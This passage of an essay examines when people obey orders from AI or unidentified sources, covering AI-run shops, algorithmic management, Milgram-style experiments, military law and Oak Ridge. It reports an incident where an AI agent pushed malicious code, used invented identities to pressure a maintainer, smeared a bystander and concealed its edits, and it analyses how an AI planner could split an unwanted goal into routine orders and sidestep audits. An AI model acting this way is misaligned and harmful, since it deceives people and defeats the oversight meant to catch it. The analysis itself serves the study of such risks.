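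The search for a replacement also depended on human intervention. The candidate missed the first interview, but the models still recommended hiring in all 21 replays. When Andon Labs reminded them of the previous employee's record, they recommended checking references first in 18 of the 21. Luna could not reach any of the referees, but it gave the candidate a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring. Andon Labs then required at least one reference. None came, so the candidate did not get the job.

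### Whose authority did Luna have?

Andon Labs legally employs everyone at the shop, guarantees their pay and gives them full legal protection. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's promise that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", to which it added, "For now." Petersson said the lab would have stepped in if the decision had been illegal or unethical, and he thought it was neither. Luna wrote that it could "technically" fire employees, but it had no contract with them that it could end.

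The staff were therefore in roughly the position of Coleman's wage-earners, taking orders from their employer's deputy. They accepted this fairly readily, as Coleman expected, even though the deputy, Luna, was a computer program. They knew which company had appointed it, what it was supposed to decide, and where to find the people who could overrule it, so its orders met Barnard's requirement of authentication about as well as an ordinary shop manager's would.

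Judging from a single interview, the dismissal did not disrupt this arrangement. The employee who spoke to Pirate Wires was not unsettled by it. He described the former colleague as unreliable and strange to work with, and he was more worried that Luna could not make the shop earn money. He had good reason to worry, since SFGate found that only about $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left by September. His account fits Barnard's prediction that colleagues would side with the organization against someone whose conduct made things harder for everybody else.

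The pay guarantee also limits how well the case applies to other workplaces. Barnard would expect an easy job with secure wages to produce a wide zone of indifference, and the staff did do most of what Luna asked. But the guarantee also gave them less reason to fear refusing. An AI manager that could cut someone's hours on its own would probably get faster obedience about the stockroom, because staff would fear losing pay, and it would be hard to tell that obedience from willing acceptance.

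### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm with an AI manager called Mona. Fortune reports that Mona itself advertised for a barista, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the job offers.

Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of the first weeks. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff said they could not cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches, because fresh tomatoes could spoil. The baristas eventually set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf that showed customers the strange things their manager had bought.

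Like the nurses in Rank and Jacobson's experiment, the baristas could talk to each other, and they knew more about eggs than Mona did. Once several people have laughed at the same bad order, each of them risks very little by refusing the next one. What Barnard called informal organization usually helps maintain obedience, but here it gave the staff a shared, public record of their manager's mistakes. None of them seems to have suffered for it, although few human managers would have left the shelf up.

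Mona and Luna were also both very lenient. According to TechFeed's description of an earlier Andon Labs post, the two had approved all 26 requests for time off and given no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. Staff at both businesses had learned that their boss would rarely penalize them, so their readiness to argue may reflect experience with these agents more than a general attitude to AI.

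### Software that assigns the work

Far more people take instructions from software that most people wouldn't call a boss. In algorithmic management, software does part of a manager's job, such as assigning tasks, setting schedules, or monitoring and rating workers. An app sends a driver to the next passenger or a courier to the next address, and a scanner directs a warehouse worker to the next shelf.

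The best figures on how common algorithmic management is come from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. In 2024 it surveyed 6,047 mid-level managers by telephone, asking whether their firms provided any of 15 algorithmic management tools (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025).

| Country | Managers whose firm provides at least one tool | Typical extent |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | 76% of managers report ten or more tools |
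| France, Germany, Italy, Spain | 76% (Italy) to 81% (France) | Most often three to five tools |
| Japan | 40% | Most often one tool |

These percentages are shares of firms, so the American figure of 90 per cent is not the share of workers who take orders from a computer. A firm counts if it provides a single tool, which may only monitor work and give no orders. Much of this software applies rules that people wrote, such as sending the nearest free driver. An instruction like that is AI-originated only if an AI system decided what it should be.

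Most of the managers were satisfied, and 60 per cent said the tools improved the quality of decisions. But 64 per cent had at least one concern about trustworthiness. Unclear accountability was the most common concern, at 28 per cent, and 27 per cent said the tools' decisions were hard to explain. If managers cannot tell who is accountable for a decision, the workers whom the software directs are unlikely to know either.

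Workers may not know the software is there. For *Algorithmic Management*, Holubová (2022) surveyed 1,395 people about tools used in recruitment, surveillance and everyday decisions at work. A third knew their workplace used such tools, a third believed it did not, and the rest knew nothing about them.

The OECD's European figures are much higher, averaging 79 per cent, which suggests that many people work under algorithmic management without realizing it. The comparison is loose because the surveys took place about two years apart and asked different questions, and firms may have bought a lot of software in between. Still, the gap between a third and four-fifths is wide enough that some of it is probably real.

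Unsourced orders arise most often in workplaces where software assigns the work. A courier knows that an app chose the next address, but an office worker who finds a changed rota in the staff portal may not know whether a supervisor or a program changed it, and may never wonder. The employer's name on the portal seems to be enough for the worker to accept the change, as the depot's name on the scanner was for the clerk. Because the employer chose the software, installed it and put its own name on the channel, it seems quite plausible that people can follow a machine's instructions about shifts and task lists without noticing their origin.

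Such systems also make it harder to see whether workers accept an order. Suppose the depot clerk's scanner displays an order to put forty boxes of saline in bay 6, but a broken pallet is blocking the way. The clerk would tell a shift manager about the pallet. If the scanner offers only a button marked "done", the clerk may put the boxes in bay 7 and press it. The depot's records then show that the order was followed, and the next clerk cannot find the saline. Workers who cannot object to an order can still quietly work around it, and anyone reading the compliance figures will count this as acceptance.

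Workers can object to the whole system by acting together. Some of Holubová's respondents said their trade unions had raised ethical issues and discussed automatic surveillance with the employer, though a third had noticed no union activity on the subject. A union that does this challenges the employer's right to manage people through the software, which a worker cannot do by declining one delivery or one shelf.

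### An AI agent with no employer behind it

In July 2026 an AI agent with no employer's name to rely on tried to get a stranger to do something. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well several models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, the institute had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters to see the most the models could do.

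In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unrequested actions against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project, where anyone may inspect the code and propose changes. The agent looked up the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept. It then invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code.

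The maintainer caught the malicious code and refused to approve it. When somebody challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), citing Reuters, identifies a bystander who helped as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas who warned the maintainer what the code contained. In response, the agent used a second account to discredit him. AISI says a member of the public who was suspicious of the code had opened it in a secure, isolated environment built for that purpose.

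The agent asked for approval but could not order anyone to give it. Nobody on the project reported to the invented people, so they had no authority of position, and the power to decide belonged to the maintainer's office. But the agent could fake agreement by making it look as if several independent people wanted the same change. The criminals who defrauded Arup did much the same when they filled a video meeting with fake colleagues. A program that can open accounts can easily imitate the group pressure that Barnard described.

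It failed here for reasons we would expect from earlier cases. The maintainer's job was to examine code from strangers, so scrutiny was routine and took no special courage. A knowledgeable person could see from the code itself that it was dangerous, without having to work out that the accounts belonged to an AI. The exchange was also public, so Demir could step in, whereas secrecy had kept the Arup employee from asking anyone.

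One refusal is weak evidence of how often such an attempt would succeed. AISI judged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. The conditions were also unusual. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope. AISI also could not establish when, or how far, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

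Other AI agents were easier to recruit than the maintainer. One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with any others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and materials it had left behind. Later agents found and used them.

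## At what point do people question or refuse an order?

People do not always refuse an order they recognize as bad. The maintainer who rejected the agent's code could see that it was dangerous, and the baristas in Stockholm knew that a high-speed oven was unsuitable for eggs, but some of Hofling's nurses noticed the overdose and went to give it anyway. In the early 1960s Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, designed an experiment in which the orders got worse in small steps, and recorded where each person stopped.

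### Milgram's experiment

Milgram (1963) described the first version in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*. Forty men from the New Haven area came to the laboratory for what they believed was a study of memory. Each met an actor posing as another volunteer, and a rigged draw made the actor the "learner" and the participant the "teacher". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room. The teacher then tested him on pairs of words and pressed a switch to give him an electric shock for each wrong answer, moving up one switch every time. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts. The learner received no shocks, but nearly all the teachers believed he did.

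When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four prompts in a fixed order:

1. "Please continue."
2. "The experiment requires that you continue."
3. "It is absolutely essential that you continue."
4. "You have no other choice, you must go on."

If the teacher still refused after the fourth, the session ended.

Of the 40 men, 26 went all the way to 450 volts. Yale students who read a description of the experiment had expected about 1 per cent to do so.

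The learner made no sound until the 300-volt shock, when he pounded on the wall. Nobody stopped before then, although they had already passed switches labelled "Very Strong Shock" and "Intense Shock". Of the 14 men who refused to continue, nine did so soon after the pounding began. Five would not go past 300 volts, and four stopped after one more shock.

In most later versions the learner complained aloud, and at 150 volts he demanded that the experimenter let him out. In one of these versions the learner had mentioned a heart condition, and 26 of 40 participants again went to the end. Seven of the 14 who refused had stopped by 150 volts, and the other seven stopped somewhere along the remaining 20 switches. The shock at 150 volts was only slightly stronger than the one before it, but the learner no longer consented, and nobody who volunteers for a memory study expects to hurt someone against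 his will.

### Do people still obey?

Ethics committees would not allow Milgram's full experiment today, but Burger (2009) repeated part of it in *Replicating Milgram*. In Milgram's version with the heart condition, 79 per cent of those who went past 150 volts continued to the end. Burger therefore stopped each session just after the learner's protest at 150 volts, once it was clear whether the participant would go on.

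*Obedience to Authority*, a teaching chapter by Uzelac and Yang (not Milgram's book of the same title), compares Burger's results with Milgram's. In Burger's study 70 per cent were ready to continue past 150 volts, against 82.5 per cent in Milgram's, and the difference was not statistically significant. If 79 per cent of Burger's willing participants had gone on to the end, about 55 per cent of the group would have reached 450 volts, but nobody knows whether people who pass 150 volts today would carry on at that rate. Burger had also excluded people who might react badly and told the rest several times that they could leave and keep their pay.

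In the most recent replication, described by Petrova (2026) in *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication*, Tomasz Grzyb and colleagues in Poland told 80 laboratory volunteers to press up to ten switches. Of the half who took orders from a male professor, 90 per cent pressed all ten, compared with 88 per cent of the half who took orders from a female professor. These figures are higher than Milgram's 65 per cent partly because the volunteers never faced the other 20 switches. With so few refusals, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of the professor's sex. Nearly 800 people who imagined the situation online did not distinguish between the professors either, though imagined obedience is a poor guide to real obedience. Grzyb's team concluded that a clear professional role matters more than the characteristics of the person in it, which is close to Barnard's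 authority of position.

### When the order comes by telephone

Milgram changed one feature of the experiment at a time to find out what weakened the experimenter's authority. In the version most relevant to orders from a distant or unknown source, described in *Obedience to Authority*, the experimenter gave the first instructions in person, then left the room and gave the rest by telephone. The number of participants who obeyed to the end fell from 26 of 40 (65 per cent) to 9 of 40 (22.5 per cent).

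Some of those who continued only pretended to obey. They kept pressing the lowest switch while telling the experimenter by telephone that they were raising the voltage. They wanted to spare the learner but found it easier to lie than to refuse. The depot clerk who puts the saline in bay 7 and presses "done" avoids an argument in the same way.

In other sessions, after someone had refused the experimenter by telephone, he could often get that person to start again by coming back in person. The order had not changed and the learner was still protesting, so the experimenter's presence must have made obedience more likely. The teacher now had to refuse him face to face and could no longer cheat without being seen. Milgram's results do not separate these two effects.

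*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined the results of 21 of Milgram's conditions, with 740 participants in total. In one condition, the experimenter left recorded instructions instead of giving orders live, and 15 of 40 people obeyed them to the end. Obedience was slightly higher than when he gave orders by telephone, although the difference could be chance and he could neither answer objections nor check whether people were following the recording. This is the closest Milgram's work comes to testing obedience to a machine, but the participants had met the experimenter and knew that he wanted them to continue.

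Distance probably weakens mainly the orders that people are reluctant to follow, and has much less effect on an order to use bay 6. Nearly all of Hofling's nurses obeyed an order given by telephone, but no patient was begging them to stop. Milgram's teachers could hear a man demanding to be let out, so they already wanted a reason to quit.

A later experiment found a smaller effect. Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) reports that Dariusz Doliński and Grzyb randomly assigned 160 people to four room arrangements, a fairer comparison than Milgram's separate experiments. With the experimenter in the room, 69 of 80 people pressed all ten switches, compared with 59 of 80 when he was elsewhere. This drop of about 12 percentage points is on the border of statistical significance, and the drop in Milgram's telephone condition was more than 40 points. The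 short procedure gave people fewer reasons to refuse, and the absent experimenter was only next door.

### Other ways the experimenter lost control

*The Perils of Obedience* describes a version of Milgram's experiment in which two experimenters of equal status gave incompatible orders, one to stop and one to go on. Nobody gave a shock past the point where they disagreed, although Haslam and colleagues also count a second part of this condition, in which 4 of the 20 participants reached 450 volts. Barnard's rule about using the complete line of communication is meant to prevent conflicting orders, but here the conflict prevented harm. However, the participants could obey one of the experimenters by doing what most of them probably wanted to do anyway. A clerk whose two managers disagree about whether to use bay 6 or bay 7 would not have such an easy choice.

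Other people's refusals were nearly as effective. When two actors posing as fellow teachers refused to go on, 36 of 40 participants joined them. When the actors instead urged participants to obey, 29 of 40 went to the end, only slightly more than the 25 of 40 in the ordinary version, perhaps because most people who could be talked into continuing were already doing so. Burger, however, found that people who watched one person refuse obeyed as often as people who saw nobody refuse. Refusal may seem normal when two people do it and eccentric when only one does, but neither experiment compared one dissenter with two.

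The victim's closeness also mattered. The number who obeyed to the end, out of 40 each time, was:

| Where the learner was | Obeyed to the end |
|---|---|
| Next room, pounding on the wall | 26 |
| Next room, shouting | 25 |
| Same room | 16 |
| Same room, with the teacher pressing the learner's hand onto the plate | 12 |

Only 3 of 20 participants went to the end when the learner was a friend or relative. At the other extreme, 37 of 40 did so when they only read out the words and somebody else pressed the switch.

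The reputation of the institution made less difference. Milgram moved the experiment to a shabby office in Bridgeport, Connecticut, under the name of an invented research firm, and 19 of 40 people still obeyed to the end. One man wrote afterwards that he had wondered whether the researchers were legitimate but never checked, and thought he should have called the police or the Better Business Bureau. Milgram suggested that people respond to the kind of institution rather than its reputation, much as they deposit money in a seedy-looking bank without much thought. If so, an unfamiliar sender may only need to look like the right kind of organization.

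Individual sessions suggest that expertise and the risk of personal liability may also help people refuse. Gretchen Brandt (a pseudonym), a medical technician, stopped at 210 volts. The experimenter assured her that the shocks were not dangerous, but she replied that she thought they were. A salesman asked at 195 volts who would be legally liable, argued that he would be as responsible as the experimenter, and stopped at 270 volts. These two cases can't show how often either factor matters.

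Haslam and colleagues analysed all 21 conditions of Milgram's experiments together and found eight features that reliably affected obedience. They included the experimenter's distance, legitimacy and consistency, the learner's closeness, and pressure from peers to disobey. The prestige of the setting was not among them. Across all conditions, 43.6 per cent of participants obeyed to the end, so most eventually refused.

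*Manufacturing Pessimism*, an article on how social psychologists developed a bleak view of human nature, cites historical research suggesting that Milgram adjusted the procedure until it produced high obedience. The exact percentages therefore deserve some caution, and the differences between conditions are more informative than the 65 per cent obedience rate. The suspicion that participants saw through the deception has less support. In Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, Niemi, Machery and Doris report that most participants said they had believed the shocks were real, and that those who obeyed and those who refused believed this to a similar degree.

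### Why did people go on?

Milgram thought people obeyed because accepting an authority can put them in an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments for carrying out someone else's wishes and so no longer feel responsible for what they do. In his account, they still care about behaving well, but judge themselves by how well they carry out the task. One participant, whom Milgram called Fred Prozi, objected repeatedly and asked who would take responsibility if something happened to the learner. The experimenter said he would. Prozi asked again at a higher voltage, got the same answer, and went on to 450 volts.

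Other evidence fits this account less well. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), an article that defends the agentic state, acknowledges that obedient participants later assigned only slightly more responsibility to the experimenter than to themselves. As the article argues, they may have felt differently while pressing the switches, but nobody asked them at the time. Many participants also sweated, trembled and tried to help the learner, which would be surprising if they had stopped feeling responsible.

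The psychologists Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) and Stephen Reicher proposed "engaged followership" instead. They argued that participants continued because they identified with the scientific project and thought the experiment worth helping, and that those who identified more with the learner refused.

Their best evidence comes from the four prompts. Only the fourth, "You have no other choice", clearly resembles an order, and it was the least successful. *Obedience without orders* (Gibson, 2019) cites an earlier analysis of two of Milgram's conditions, in which the experimenter used this prompt on 23 people. Two of them gave further shocks, and only one reached 450 volts. In Burger's replication, nobody continued after hearing the fourth prompt.

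This does not prove that blunt orders fail, because anyone who heard the fourth prompt had already resisted the other three. Haslam, Reicher and Birney (2014) dealt with this problem by giving each participant only one of the prompts throughout an online task. Participants had to choose negative words to describe groups of people in pictures, starting with Nazis and ending with happy families. Those who read "The experiment requires that you continue" were the most likely to finish, while those who read that they had no choice gave up significantly earlier.

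The result also fits Barnard's view that people accept an order more easily when it seems impersonal. "The experiment requires" presents the demand as part of a shared task, while "you have no other choice" sounds like one person trying to dominate another. But describing a family unkindly on a website harms nobody, so the study provides little evidence about how people resolve a moral conflict. Defenders of the agentic state theory add that the fourth prompt contradicted an earlier promise that participants could leave, and that even a polite request from an authority can work as a command.

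More direct tests have gone against engaged followership. The 2025 article reports that Grzyb and colleagues found equally high obedience when they presented the study as a commercial marketing test, which few people can feel much loyalty to. In *The effect of experimenter identification on (dis)obedience and its mechanisms*, Le and Caspar (2026) had participants send real, mildly painful shocks to another person. Those who identified strongly with the experimenter refused about as often as those who did not. The theory predicts a difference, but because Le and Caspar measured identification rather than changing it, their study does not rule out an effect.

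Many participants may have dreaded a confrontation. The 2025 article cites a comparison by Künstler (2024), who sorted Milgram's conditions by whether stopping meant starting a direct confrontation with the experimenter. On average, 55 per cent of participants went to the end in conditions where it did, compared with 11 per cent in the others. The conditions also differed in other ways, but fear of confrontation would explain why people lied to the experimenter on the telephone and gave in when he returned.

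Gibson argues that the authority lay in the whole arrangement of laboratory, roles and procedure, and that the prompts were a last resort for when this arrangement failed. For example, one man who had to force the learner's hand onto the plate went to 450 volts without arguing, and the experimenter never needed the stronger prompts. An organization that gets its work done through screens and task lists may likewise seldom need to give anything that sounds like an order.

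### What would happen with an unknown or artificial source?

None of Milgram's conditions used an unsourced order or an AI, but the explanations lead to different expectations.

If people obey harmful orders by handing responsibility to an authority, an unsourced order gives them nobody to hand it to, and an AI that accepts it cannot lose its job or go to prison. Prozi might not have continued if a machine had told him that it accepted responsibility. This would fit the finding that people follow unethical instructions less when an AI supervisor gives them. However, people might hand responsibility to the employer that installed the system, or even to the software, as the managers with an AI "employee" did when they gave it more of the accountability.

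If engaged followership is right, the purpose of an order matters more than its author. A hospital worker who believes in the hospital would follow an AI's instruction that plainly helps patients, and might follow one of unknown origin for the same reason. The worker would resist an AI that seemed to serve only the company that sold it. People should therefore obey an AI more often if it explains how each task helps patients than if it only issues commands.

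If people obey partly because they fear confrontation, they should also find it easier to disobey a screen than a person standing beside them. But some would probably pretend to comply rather than refuse openly, as some participants did when Milgram's experimenter gave orders by telephone.

### Manifestly unlawful orders

In US military law, a soldier may assume that an order is lawful unless it is plainly not. Under the rules collected in the Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a soldier disobeys it "at the subordinate's peril". The inference does not cover a "patently illegal" order, such as an order to commit a crime. Lawyers often call such an order manifestly unlawful.

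Soldiers must refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war. The Defense Department's examples are orders to fire on shipwrecked people and orders to kill defenceless people who have surrendered and are under effective control. Soldiers do not have to screen other orders for doubtful points of law. Soldiers prosecuted for carrying out an unlawful order have a defence unless they knew it was unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known.

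The rule resembles Barnard's scheme in that most orders need no questioning and some are so clearly wrong that a soldier must refuse them. Barnard also described orders near the neutral line, which people might accept or reject, but the law largely requires soldiers to obey these. A soldier's conscience does not excuse disobedience to a lawful order, and outside wartime the maximum penalty for wilfully disobeying a superior officer includes five years' confinement. The law also holds everyone to the standard of an ordinary person, whereas Barnard's zone varies from person to person.

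A soldier who doubts an order can ask the superior to clarify it or can seek legal advice, and the Orders Project puts service members in touch with experienced lawyers. There may not be time for either. The soldier must comply immediately unless the order expressly or implicitly allows delay. A soldier who refuses and is wrong about the law can be punished even if the doubt was sincere.

The best-known American application of the rule is *United States v. Calley* (1973). In March 1968 US soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. Lieutenant William Calley, who led a platoon there, said his captain had ordered the killings, but the captain denied it. The trial judge told the military jury that such an order would not excuse Calley if he knew it was unlawful or if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. The jury convicted him of murdering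 at least 22 people. On appeal, his lawyers argued that this standard was unfair to soldiers of less than ordinary understanding. The Court of Military Appeals upheld the conviction, reasoning that any soldier, however ignorant, would have known he could not kill these people. Even so, some of Calley's men had obeyed his order to shoot captives, while at least one had refused.

The source of an order also matters in law. A court can convict someone of wilfully disobeying a superior commissioned officer only if the accused actually knew that the order came from such an officer. The form of the order and the way it arrives do not matter, so a text message can bind a soldier as firmly as a shouted command. Ignoring an order from a source the soldier could not identify would not be this offence. But if an officer issues an order that an AI wrote, the soldier knows that an officer issued it and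 can presume that it is lawful.

### What triggers scrutiny or refusal

The evidence is stronger for some triggers than for others, and most of it concerns refusal rather than quieter forms of scrutiny, such as asking a colleague.

| Trigger | Evidence | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Haslam and colleagues: obedience fell from 65% to 30% as the learner came closer | The harm was immediate pain; many harmful office orders affect people out of sight |
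| Relevant expertise | Most nurses refused an overdose of a drug they knew | They could also consult colleagues |
| Personal cost | More than a third broke the rule in the coins task, where obeying cost $1.20 | The cost was the same for everyone, so the study did not test its effect |
| Conflicting superiors | Milgram: no shocks past the point of disagreement | Only 20 participants, and one order let them stop |
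| Dissenting peers | Milgram: 36 of 40 joined two people who refused | Burger found no effect from one person refusing |
| Odd channel | Milgram: obedience fell from 65% to 22.5% by telephone | The telephone also ended supervision, and Hofling's nurses obeyed a telephone order |

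## Could many acceptable orders add up to something nobody would accept?

Visible harm and the other triggers of refusal work only if somebody notices something wrong with a particular order. But an undertaking could be objectionable as a whole even if every order in it looked fine to the person who received it. The argument that an AI could take advantage of this goes as follows:

1. People carry out routine orders without questioning their authority.
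2. A planner can divide a large undertaking into routine orders.
3. An AI system can do the planning and issue the orders.
4. Therefore an AI could direct an organization towards an end that its members would reject.

Suppose the hospital depot asks an AI planner to cut transport costs, and the planner finds that it is cheapest to stop supplying a small hospital at the end of a long road. The clerk gets an order to move forty boxes of saline from bay 2 to bay 6. A driver gets a shorter route, and a buyer gets a slightly smaller purchase order. All three would refuse an order to leave a hospital without saline, but none of them has been given that order.

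The conclusion is only that this could happen. It plainly could with a single delivery route, but that is much less clear for an undertaking that takes hundreds of people and months of work.

Barnard's theory supports the claim that people don't question routine orders they think come from the right office. But what counts as routine varies from person to person. The order to empty bay 2 looks routine to the clerk, but a dispatcher who knows that those boxes were for the small hospital would want to know why they had moved. The argument therefore works only if every order reaches someone who doesn't know enough to object.

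### Divided knowledge at Oak Ridge

During the Second World War, the United States built a secret town at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to produce enriched uranium for the atomic bomb. About 75,000 people lived there by 1945, and very few knew what it was for.

In one of the plants, young women, many of them just out of high school, operated machines called calutrons, which use magnets to separate the forms of uranium. Their supervisors taught them to watch a panel of meters and turn knobs to keep the needles in the right range. Most of the operators learned what they had been making when the government announced the bombing of Hiroshima.

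Not knowing didn't harm the operators' work. Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer in charge of the district, held a production contest between them and the scientists working for Ernest Lawrence, the calutron's inventor. The operators won. The usual explanation is that the scientists kept stopping to investigate why a needle had moved, while the operators just turned the knob.

Oak Ridge shows that thousands of people will work for years towards a goal they don't know. It is weaker evidence that they would do so for someone they couldn't identify. The workers knew which company employed them and that they were working for the American war effort. They had also accepted secrecy as a condition of the job, and billboards around the town reminded them of it. An order not to ask questions was inside their zone of indifference because they trusted the institution that gave it.

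Many of the workers celebrated when they heard the news, and they would probably have turned the knobs just as willingly if they had known what the work was for, so the case also doesn't show that people will unknowingly work towards an end they would reject. The objections came mainly from people who did know. In July 1945 dozens of scientists at Oak Ridge's laboratory signed a petition asking the government to demonstrate the weapon before using it without restriction. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, where the project designed the bomb, had left in 1944 after concluding that Germany was not going to build one.

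Keeping people ignorant could also make work slower and more dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers at Oak Ridge were storing uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction, because nobody had told them this was possible. At Los Alamos, he supervised young soldiers who ran calculating machines. They solved three problems in nine months without knowing what the numbers were for. After Feynman got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months, partly because they began to invent better methods. He told these stories many years later, so the figures may be rough. But the stories suggest that a planner can divide up work like turning knobs much more easily than work in which people have to spot mistakes or improve the method.

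The project also needed a layer of scientists, engineers and officers who understood enough of it to divide up the remaining work. A human director who wanted to cut off the small hospital would likewise need somebody to plan the routes and stock levels, and that person might object or tell someone. An AI planner might write every order itself, so if AI adds anything new to the argument, it is probably that nobody in the middle has to understand the plan.

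### Can an AI issue the orders?

The staff of Andon Market already take daily instructions from an AI, and apps direct couriers and drivers, so an AI can clearly issue routine orders. In one small case, such instructions added up to something objectionable. Nils Köbis and colleagues, in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, cite a ride-hailing company whose profit-maximizing software sent drivers messages urging them to relocate. Each driver saw just a suggestion to go to another part of town, but the purpose was to create an artificial shortage and push up fares.

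The drivers may not have minded, since higher fares can benefit them too. Some have tried the same thing themselves. *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (2023), an essay by Adam Elkus in The New Atlantis, describes Uber and Lyft drivers who banded together to make the companies' software raise prices. People who receive hundreds of instructions from one system may learn more about how it works than its owners want them to.

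The ride-hailing case also shows that the AI doesn't need a hostile aim. A person can set a vague goal and leave the software to find an objectionable way of reaching it. Köbis and colleagues tested how readily people do this. Participants privately saw the results of ten die rolls and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Among those who wrote the software an explicit rule for each number, about 75 per cent were honest. Among those who only set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", the share fell to about 15 per cent.

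Some of these people probably knew what the dial would do, but they didn't have to spell out the cheating, and that seems to have been enough for them to go ahead with it. A depot manager who sets a planner to "lowest cost" may likewise get a plan they would never have written down, and may prefer not to look at it closely.

### How likely is it that nobody asks?

Suppose that an undertaking takes *n* orders and that recipients query each order with probability *p*, independently of all the others. The chance that a given order raises no query is 1 − *p*, so the chance that none of them does is

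(1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Chance of a query per order | 100 orders | 500 orders | 5,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |

If people query one order in a hundred, someone will almost certainly query at least one order in a project that takes 500. If they query one in a thousand, probably no one will. None of the experiments on obedience measured how often people query routine orders, so we don't know which rate is closer to that of an ordinary workplace.

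Dividing a job into more orders doesn't necessarily help the planner. If each of a hundred orders has a 1 per cent chance of being queried, there is a 37 per cent chance that none will be. The chance is the same for a thousand orders at 0.1 per cent each. Splitting each order into ten helps only if each piece is less than a tenth as likely to raise a question as the original order. That may be impossible beyond some point, because people also ask about innocent orders when they can't read the label or somebody has renumbered the bays.

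The formula assumes independence, which real workplaces don't have, and the error can go either way.

People in the same workplace share habits. Suppose that nine workplaces in ten have a frightening boss and nobody queries orders, while in the tenth people query 10 per cent of them. The average is still 1 per cent, but the chance that nobody in a randomly chosen workplace queries any of 500 orders rises from 0.7 per cent to about 90 per cent. Habit can have a similar effect over time. Someone who has followed 200 harmless instructions from the scanner may look less carefully at the next.

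But a pattern can also become easier to see as more orders arrive. If the chance of a query is 0.1 per cent for each of the first 250 orders and 1 per cent for each of the remaining 250, the chance that nobody asks is about 6 per cent, compared with 61 per cent if it stays at 0.1 per cent throughout. One conspicuous step can matter more than all the rest. To cut off the small hospital, somebody eventually has to cancel its standing order, and the person who gets that instruction may be as likely to query it as not. The chance that nobody asks would then be at most 50 per cent, even if nobody would question the other 499 orders.

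A query also may not expose the plan. The clerk asks why the saline is going to bay 6, hears that bay 2 needs cleaning, and goes back to work. If each of *n* orders has a probability *p* of being queried, and each query has a probability *d* of exposing the plan, the chance that the plan survives is (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. With 500 orders and a 1 per cent chance of a query each, we should expect about five queries. If one query in fifty exposes the plan, it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving. If one in five does, its chance is 37 per cent.

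Much depends on who answers a clerk's question. If the planner answers questions about its own orders, it can give a reason that satisfies the clerk, while a dispatcher might say that those boxes were supposed to go out on Tuesday. Even a good answer may go unnoticed among the others. If the depot issues 10,000 orders in a month and staff query 1 per cent of them, supervisors will hear roughly 100 questions, and only about five will concern the planner's 500 orders.

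And somebody who discovers the plan still has to raise the alarm, as nobody did at first in the Kentucky restaurant.

### Who can see the whole pattern?

The calculation so far includes only the people who receive the orders. But an organization also has people whose job is to look at totals. Without knowing about any particular box, an auditor who counts the depot's stock or an accountant who compares this month's deliveries with last month's can find that a hospital has dropped off the list.

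Other departments can notice too, without suspecting an AI or anybody else, because they defend their own budgets. A sales department that loses a customer will want to know why. A transport manager who loses a van to another route will complain, and someone will then have to explain the change.

Spending gave the atomic bomb project away in this sense. Workers could learn very little about the project from their tasks, but it cost about $2 billion, too much to look routine. In 1943 a Senate committee investigating waste in military contracts, led by Harry Truman, began asking about one of the project's sites. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told Truman that he knew about the project personally and that it was secret. The check on spending had worked, but Truman trusted Stimson and agreed to stop asking.

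An AI planner pursuing an end that its organization would reject might have no one like Stimson to vouch for it. It might not need anyone to if the auditor took its figures from the planner's own reports, because the audit would then not be independent of the planner.

For many undertakings, the most basic check is that somebody outside will notice the result even if everybody inside has missed the plan. The small hospital, for example, runs out of saline and telephones the depot. That may be good enough when the harm comes slowly and the depot can send a van the same day. It doesn't help when a plan does irreversible damage as soon as it is complete, and those are the plans that most worry people who write about AI risk.

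### What do writers on AI risk expect people to do?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how a very capable AI might take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that such an AI might have. They include social manipulation, which could win it support, and economic productivity, which would give it money. In his scenario, the AI pretends to be cooperative while it prepares.

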